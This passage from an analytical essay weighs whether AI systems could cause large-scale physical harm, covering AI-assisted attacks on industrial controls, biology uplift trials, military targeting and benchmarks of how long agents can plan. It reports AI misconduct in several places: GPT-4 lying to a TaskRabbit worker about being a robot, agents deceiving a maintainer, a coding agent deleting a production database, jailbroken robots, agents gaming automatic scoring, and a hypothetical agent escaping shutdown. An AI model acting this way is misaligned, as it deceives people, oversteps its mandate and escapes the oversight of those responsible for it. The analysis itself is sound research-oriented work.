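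In September Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said of AI-assisted attacks that "the wave is coming." He also said the measures that would have stopped yesterday's attacks will stop those of the next 18 months (Starks 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). He urged operators to keep certain devices offline, especially those connected to critical infrastructure (Combs 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies*). Under its new strategy, the bureau promises to place a specialist in industrial control systems at every field office. On 30 November it began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help utilities, banks and local governments defend themselves against AI-driven attacks (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*).

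In these statements, both agencies warn about people who use AI, and neither claims that an AI system could cause a physical catastrophe by itself. Both think ordinary precautions still work.

### How a restricted ability spreads

OpenAI can limit who uses Astra, but it can't control what other developers publish. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and AISI made a similar estimate for cyber tasks in July. If the lag is six months, anyone with suitable hardware will be able to run a model with Astra's September 2026 abilities by about March 2027, without OpenAI's refusals, filters or monitors. On this argument, restricting Astra only delays wider access to these abilities, so the safety of today's public models matters less than whether society can prepare before open-weight models match Astra.

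On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to automate intrusions. Attackers can connect it to many models. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI found that they mostly chose the Flash models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. They chose these models because they were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when the attacker described the job as a security test. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies kept circulating, and a published model is just as hard to recall.

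So attackers do use freely available models rather than waiting for the best ones. But the alert is mainly about break-ins and stolen data. It lists energy among the sectors attackers had targeted but reports no damage to equipment. And a lag measured as an average over many tests may be longer on the hardest tasks, which are the basis for Astra's label.

The lag also gives defenders time to use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. This should work reasonably well for web browsers, which update themselves every few weeks, but it works much less well for a chemical plant that stops for maintenance once a year and runs controllers that no longer receive updates. The diffusion argument is therefore stronger for industrial sites than for most of the internet, provided that finding flaws is what has been holding attackers back.

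### What the warnings measure, and who benefits from them

None of the tests that OpenAI described in support of the Critical designation involved a PLC, a pump or a safety valve. They show that Astra can take over computers, but the designation doesn't establish what it could do to the equipment those computers control. A model could also do physical harm without reaching the Critical level, since many plants are not hardened at all. Experts interviewed in August for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) said that AI mainly cuts the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses.

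The people making these claims also have a stake in them. AI developers sell their products partly on how powerful they are, so a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also works as advertising. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". Most of Sabin's experts work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, and government agencies have budgets to defend.

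I would not dismiss the evidence on these grounds.

AISI's own test supports OpenAI's claim about hacking, and AISI does not sell models, so it lacks a seller's motive to exaggerate. The designation also hurt OpenAI by delaying parts of Astra's development and making the product more awkward to use. Not all security firms say what would suit them best, either. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks that AI leaders' talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the crime and warfare that AI already assists. According to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which relays a Financial Times article from November, he said the situation is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise.

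The two camps disagree less about defence than their headlines suggest. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that experts think established security and policy measures can largely control the risk. Haigh and Bilnoski say roughly the same. Lee agrees that defenders could win but doesn't expect them to, and for a water company with old controllers and little money, that may matter more than how capable the next model is.

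## The case that autonomy and direct access are the wrong test

Some engineers and security officials expect damage to come from people who use AI as a tool, or from AI that fails in a job somebody gave it. Neither requires a system that can carry a plan through alone, so they think both views described so far leave out most of the danger by focusing on how much of an attack an AI system could manage by itself. Rescorla (2026) described both risks in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writing that existing models are already useful to attackers and that AI systems "can misbehave badly" even when nobody is attacking them.

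On this view, it matters little that a model working alone might fail at one of the first links in the chain.

### Failure in an assigned job

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who has worked on software for nuclear plants and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West accused AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They meant that these groups replace established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones, which lowers the standard AI must meet to be used where lives depend on it.

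The established methods start from a particular use. Engineers decide how often a system may fail in that use, then demand evidence that it fails less often. They don't consider whether the system can plan or has aims of its own. For example, the third of four safety levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic protection systems, requires a system to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating that level by testing alone would therefore take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, under conditions that resemble the real plant. METR's headline time horizon, by comparison, describes tasks that a model fails half the time.

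A model can also cause harm at a plant it is not connected to. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra criticised proposals to use language models to draft nuclear licensing documents. A mistake in such a document could leave a reactor with inadequate protection if human reviewers also missed it.

In February 2026, the technology consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2028 a misconfigured AI system will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. In one of its examples, a model misclassifies an ordinary change in electricity demand as instability and unnecessarily cuts off parts of the grid. Gartner sells advice on such risks, and the shutdown it predicts may not cause physical damage.

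Some plants already have the connections needed for such a failure. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control systems, and for another 26% the respondents weren't sure, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). If someone compromised that connection, a target temperature or pressure might exceed what the equipment can bear, or change too fast for the process, which would trigger a safety shutdown. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking an AI system's settings against the equipment's limits, as control systems already do with settings entered by human operators, and having a person approve any change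 that affects safety.

Agents with too much authority have already done expensive damage. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) reports a case that Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity described at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. Each step passed the controls, but nothing checked whether deleting the database was part of the job. In another case, an agent's error destroyed an industrial controller.

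These incidents support Khlaaf's framing of the risk better than they support Gartner's date. None came close to killing anyone, and a fault in a control system has to get past separate protection equipment before it causes a disaster. The danger would rise sharply if operators used AI in the protection equipment too.

### Models already on the market

Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, also spoke at Black Hat. CBINEWS' *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) reported that he advised people to worry less about the newest models than about those already on sale, which he compared to a crocodile already in the boat. Many of the weaknesses these models find lie in how an organisation has set up its systems, so the attacker doesn't need the software's source code. As evidence, the article describes a worm, or self-spreading program, that University of Toronto researchers built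 around an open-weight model from 2025. The worm found known flaws and bad settings in a test network by itself and adapted as it spread.

Inglis thinks the defenders can win. "Beneficial use of AI lags behind malevolent use by choice," he said, according to SC Media. He thought the most important event of April 2026 was the creation of Project Glasswing, rather than the announcement of Claude Mythos. The project gave technology firms and government agencies early access to the model so they could repair flaws.

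John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said obscurity used to partly protect industrial systems, because few people understood them and attackers rarely did. He said this knowledge is now available on demand, and an attacker can have an agent learn the system and do the work. Groups a tier below the best state hackers would then have abilities that only the best had before.

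He is probably right that a lack of knowledge has held attackers back. The security company Kaspersky counted about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of these, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the refrigeration compressors by changing valve settings. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. The code that copied ZionSiphon to USB drives worked, but its author had not finished the functions for damaging a plant, and a coding mistake made it delete itself before doing anything. A language model might have helped the author finish those functions, which is roughly what Hultquist fears.

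Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, has the same worry about publicly available technical drawings and manuals. She said "hacktivists or anyone determined enough" could learn how a plant's controls work, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

A test by the security company Frenos supports Hultquist more than Inglis. Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, using information it supplied and simulated environments. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. So the models that did well in this test were mostly ones whose developers can still refuse requests and close accounts. That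 gap may not last if open-weight models stay only months behind the best models. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, and Frenos withheld the models' names, which makes its figures hard to check.

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write programs for breaking into a common family of Siemens PLCs. The attackers had also built tools that looked like legitimate monitoring software and could change a controller's program. The agencies thought the attackers were mainly studying the equipment to prepare for later disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, said that a typical small utility has one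 IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Such a utility faces much the same problem whether the attacker is an AI system or a person using one.

Cyberattacks still rarely have physical effects. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks, counted 57 worldwide in 2025 that did, most of them presumably far below any of the thresholds for large-scale damage.

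### Biology

A language model doesn't need access to any machine to help someone grow a pathogen, because the model supplies knowledge and the person does the laboratory work. Most of the sceptics' objections about valves and protection systems therefore don't apply. If the result were an epidemic, it could pass even OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths.

The best direct evidence is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, which was the trial's main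 measure.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The results rule out a very large benefit for beginners, such as raising the success rate to 30%, but not a near doubling of the rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant.

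The participants were beginners, so the result is little evidence of what a trained biologist could gain. It also leaves open how much people could gain from the models of 2026, which are much stronger in other fields. Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial using those models.

Computer-based tests have given more worrying results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners without them. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty. Keeping cells alive takes manual skill, and a beginner may not be able to describe what went wrong well enough for a model to help. If that is the main obstacle, better models will help less than their test scores suggest, at least until they can watch the work and correct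 it. For now, safety decisions have to rest on the laboratory trial's null result, which is for models that are more than a year old.

### Weapons and robots

Armed forces deliberately give AI access to lethal equipment. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that attention to "hypothetical and narrow themes", chiefly AI's possible help with biological and other unconventional weapons, has crowded out discussion of the AI that militaries already use to find targets.

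The most notorious example is Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers described to Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine in 2024. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers had to approve each target, but some spent only about 20 seconds on each, despite knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

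In Ukraine, AI mostly takes over at the end of a drone's flight. A pilot chooses the target, and software then steers the drone to it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Some weapons need less supervision. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not establish that any of them had killed someone while operating that way.

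US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. In February 2026 Amodei refused to let the US military use Claude in such weapons and said the best models were not yet reliable enough. He agrees with Khlaaf on this point, though he has a much higher opinion of what the models can do.

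Most of the software in these weapons does image recognition and data analysis, which don't require long-term planning. The number of deaths in Gaza is far above every threshold in the first section, but nobody can say how many would have happened without Lavender, since an air force can destroy a city with targets that people chose by hand. Military use is good evidence that AI can contribute to large-scale killing when a state wants it to, but weak evidence that AI has made such killing possible for anyone who couldn't do it before. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so much of the American use would not count under it.

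Civilian robots are a smaller worry for now. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues tricked the language models controlling three robots, including a robot dog already on sale, into accepting every harmful task they tried. The safeguards were poor, but a robot dog can't do much damage by itself. The result would matter more if one model controlled a fleet of vehicles or heavy machines.

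### People as hands

An AI system without a body could also get a person to act for it. In the best-known case, a test described in OpenAI's 2023 report on the safety of GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had helped the model, so the test demonstrated deception but not independent planning. AI agents have since deceived a software maintainer without anyone asking them to.

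Criminals have gone much further by using AI as a tool. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of colleagues. Criminals could use the same trick to reach machinery, because plant staff often approve changes or remote access by telephone or radio when they recognise the caller's voice. Help Net Security reported that one in five respondents to the SANS survey had come across deepfakes aimed at site personnel, but its article doesn't include the success rate.

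These cases show that a person can provide access that an AI system lacks, but not that the system could recruit someone for a killing. The worker and the Arup employee both thought they were doing something harmless, and that belief is harder to sustain when a task is more obviously dangerous or needs more people.

### What autonomy adds

People who think autonomy does matter can accept nearly all of this. They reply that human attackers are few, need sleep and often hold back, and that an autonomous system has none of these limits.

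AI agents could make a disaster more likely simply by attacking more sites, even if they are no more skilled than human intruders. Suppose one site in 500 is so badly protected that an intruder could cause a disaster there. A human team that gets through 20 sites a year has about a 4% chance of hitting at least one such site, while agents that get through 2,000 have about a 98% chance. These figures are invented, but there are early signs that agents are letting attackers reach more targets. One person used AI agents against at least 14 companies in more than 1,000 sessions, according to logs recovered by the security researchers OALABS and cited in IOActive's *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026). insider.gr's *Η επίθεση στη Hugging Face σηματοδοτεί την έναρξη μιας επικίνδυνης εποχής κυβερνοεπιθέσεων* reports that Michael Dalton of OpenAI said at Black Hat that attackers should soon be expected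 to deploy whole teams of agents deliberately.

Agents also leave defenders less time. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described an attack in which more than 30 agents overwhelmed a company's defences, stole its data and locked its files in 14 minutes. An attack that fast may be over before a human defender has read the first alert. The Washington Post article, relayed by enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, rightly treats this as a case of people using AI against other people.

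Reluctance may be the most important of the three for physical damage. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in blowing up a pipeline, because they want money and hurting people is bad for business. States fear retaliation. A large plot also needs helpers, any of whom may refuse or go to the police. AI agents could replace some of those helpers, and in the OALABS logs the models objected only about ten times that a request broke the rules. Developers can train models to refuse more often, but removing such safeguards from a published model is "trivial", according to Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

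This reply works better for some harms than for others. Running many agents helps a great deal when the targets are thousands of small water companies, but much less in biology, where the obstacle may be one person's skill at the bench, which more agents would not supply. Even if agents replace an attacker's helpers, someone has to want the attack, so Harrington's criminals would still have no reason to blow up the pipeline. Defenders can also run agents around the clock. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* reports that Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing AI hacking, thinks AI has so far favoured defenders.

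Even if a person starts the attack, an agent that rented or stole its own computing power could carry on after that person wanted it to stop. "So now there's no one to turn you off," said Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies, in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). His example is hypothetical, but it doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own, so it applies even if LeCun is right that the agents in the summer's incidents only did what people had asked of them.

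## How long AI systems can hold to a plan

The length of plan an AI system can carry through limits what it can do without help, whether it works alone or for a human attacker. Researchers measure this mainly with logic puzzles that have exact rules and with software tasks that take a skilled person from seconds to days. The best models have improved greatly on both since 2023. They do less well on ordinary, messy work, and very few of the tests include an opponent or the possibility of an irreversible mistake.

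### Planning as a puzzle

In Kambhampati's sense of planning, each permitted action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A valid plan is a sequence of permitted actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken.

Blocksworld, the standard example, has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. In a problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), block 3 sits on block 1, block 1 sits on block 4, and block 2 stands alone on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. The shortest plan has four moves:

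1. Take block 3 off block 1 and put it on the table.
2. Take block 1 off block 4 and put it on the table.
3. Put block 2 on block 4.
4. Put block 3 back on block 1.

Block 3 started in the right place, but the hand has to move it to free block 4. A program that never undid a correct placement could not solve the problem. Trying every possibility also soon becomes impractical, since four blocks have 73 possible arrangements and ten have almost 59 million. Classical planners, the programs that specialists write for such problems, search selectively, using estimates of how far each arrangement is from the goal to decide what to explore next.

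Early language models were bad at planning. GPT-4 fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models. The companion study *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 and another model of the time did poorly on problems with no more than five blocks, most of which could be solved in eight actions or fewer. People also had some difficulty with the puzzles, finding the shortest plan about 70% of the time in a preliminary trial. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, and found that even the best language model did not plan robustly.

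That verdict no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated to include a model from 2026, compared language models with classical planners on 360 problems written for the study. The problems were of eight kinds, and a separate program checked every plan. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models worked without tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core, and the strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

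The researchers also repeated Kambhampati's test, in which random strings replace all the meaningful names.

| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The loss from renaming shrinks as the models improve, from 100% for GPT-4.1 to about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of Gemini's success may still come from memory, because its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone. On the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after renaming, so recall cannot explain most of the result. Its ability is uneven, however, as it solved all 45 problems of one kind but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu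 solved 31.

The claim that language models cannot plan in Kambhampati's technical sense is therefore out of date. An agent can also run a classical planner as a tool, which matters more in practice than whether the model could have planned without one. But each of these problems came with a complete and correct list of actions and their effects. An intruder in an unfamiliar waterworks has no such list and would have to work out the rules from manuals, drawings and the plant's behaviour, possibly while it is running.

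### Errors, and recovering from them

If a model's errors are independent and it never repairs them, it can complete ln *s* / ln *p* steps with an overall success rate of *s*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws attention to this effect. This gain of 0.9 percentage points looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

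The same study found that real models' accuracy changes during a long task and that they sometimes correct themselves. Correction makes an even larger difference than accuracy, as the next table shows for an agent that gets one independent retry whenever it notices an error.

| Accuracy per step | Share of errors noticed | 32 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 72% | 37% | Almost never |
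| 99% | Half | 85% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | None | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | All | 92% | 78% | 8% |
| 99% | All | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Long tasks fail mostly because of errors the agent doesn't notice. Over 100 steps, an agent that gets 95% of steps right and catches every error is twice as likely to succeed as one that gets 99% right and catches none. If an agent notices only half of its errors, retrying can at most halve its failure rate, even if every retry succeeds.

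There is some direct evidence that agents have learned to recover from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examines 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had already failed, while the later model was much more likely to change its approach. Both struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

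Splitting a task into tiny pieces can raise reliability much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for each move, repeats the call until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes, and discards answers that show signs of confusion.

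The voting works because several calls have to make the same error before the system chooses a wrong move. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, the calls are independent, and an answer wins once it leads by three votes. A wrong answer would then win about once in a million moves, and the system would complete a million-move puzzle without error about a third of the time. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that success rate to about 99%.

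This result shows execution rather than planning, since the method for solving the puzzle is well known and the full state of the pegs is always visible. Voting also can't correct an error that every call to the model makes. If a model is wrong about how a plant's cooling system works, a thousand copies of it may well select the same wrong valve.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR bases its time horizons on whole tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, skilled professionals work under roughly the same conditions as the AI agents, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the human time for the rest. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and staff look for runs in which it cheated the automatic scoring.

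METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time *t* grows:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls off around that length. METR means a long task to be something like tracking down a fault in a complicated program, where each repair reveals another problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each solve one.

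The first four figures below come from the January 2026 edition, which METR (2026) based on a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
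| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the range for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. The ranges are wide because the tests have too few hard tasks. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is at or beyond the longest ones tested, and results on a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

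The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would more than double or halve the horizons. Their growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

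According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is therefore a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. Progress since 2025 has been on the longer, harder tasks.

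METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They remain much better at work a program can check than at work that calls for judgment.

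### Beyond the 50% mark

Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple rule for estimating an agent's horizon at higher success rates. He noticed that METR's early results fitted a constant failure rate per minute of human working time, the assumption behind the earlier illustration of Marcus's point. If the rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

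Under the rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is shorter than Ord's rule predicts. (Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours.) Older models also fell short of the rule's predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where the rule predicts 19.

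People do not fail at a constant rate. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed under 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though he also pointed out that mixing stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

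Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) drops his earlier assumption that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. It accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. For every AI model Hamilton examined, the best fit had a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. Compared with a constant rate, this implies that agents do better at very long tasks and worse at short ones.

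The choice of curve matters a lot at high reliability. In the table below, the constant-rate curve uses only the 16-hour horizon, while the other two curves also pass through the measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 12.5% |
| Weibull | 3 h 6 min | 2 min | 23% |
| METR's curve | 3 h 6 min | 4 min | 28% |

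With Naam's figure of 4 hours, the two shorter 99% horizons would be about 5 and 10 minutes. When Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve and METR's curve to the data, the resulting 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", and no precise estimate of them is reliable. On any of these curves, though, a model that completes half of all two-day jobs reaches a 99% success rate only on jobs that take minutes.

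Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. The average risk is about 25% in the first hour. By the eleventh hour, the average among the tasks still running is about 1%, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, even though the hourly risk for each kind of task has stayed the same.

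Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. Zhao found no model whose repeated runs clearly supported a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs suggested a rising rate, but this result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer data, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The question is open, and it matters for a long attack because a rising rate would mean that agents tend to fail after most of the work is done.

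In the repeated runs, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it has a 50% chance of completing a random task in one attempt. Three attempts raise that to about 63%, rather than the 87.5% that independent attempts would give, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who can switch targets much more than one who has to solve a particular problem.

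### Less tidy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar drop.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September, OpenAI had reported that people stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

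These numbers look very low compared with a 16-hour horizon, especially as OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because the figures are based on different people's times. METR's testers see a task for the first time, and an expert who already knows the program may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might then take the expert about an hour and a half, which is not far from the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time.

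Naam, a writer and investor, argues that this cannot account for the whole difference. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend would give tasks 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, but the size of that allowance is his own judgment. Employees also choose which jobs to give an agent, so company data cover neither a random sample of work nor the hardest part of it. I think the gap is real but its size is poorly known.

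Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The models included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's general index of capability. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep a simple operation going for months of simulated time. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee for a vending machine. No single decision is difficult. The best models of the time usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed, often after a small error such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. Agents rarely recovered, and running out of memory did not fully explain the collapses. Newer models probably last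 longer, but the failures are still a warning about plans that require an agent to track a changing situation accurately.

### One chance, with an opponent

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reproduces much of METR's own list of ways in which its tasks are easier than real work. The tasks involve no other agents, few involve scarce resources, and very few penalize a single mistake. Most also take place in an environment that changes only when the agent acts. An attack on a defended plant would differ in all of these ways.

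The test results apply best to the preparatory stages of an attack. Studying manuals, writing programs and looking for a way into a network are software work with frequent feedback, and most mistakes can be corrected. METR measures AI systems against newcomers, which suits this case better than office work because an intruder is also new to the network. AISI's exercises on simulated networks measure the ability to get into a network more directly than general software tasks do.

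Recovering from mistakes helps an AI agent less when a defender can detect them. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step makes about one mistake in 100 steps, and with perfect recovery it would almost always finish. But a failed login or a crashed program can leave a trace that alerts a defender, even if the agent then corrects the error. If one in ten mistakes alerts a defender who ends the attack, the agent's chance of completing 100 steps is at most about 90%. If half of them do, it is at most about 61%.

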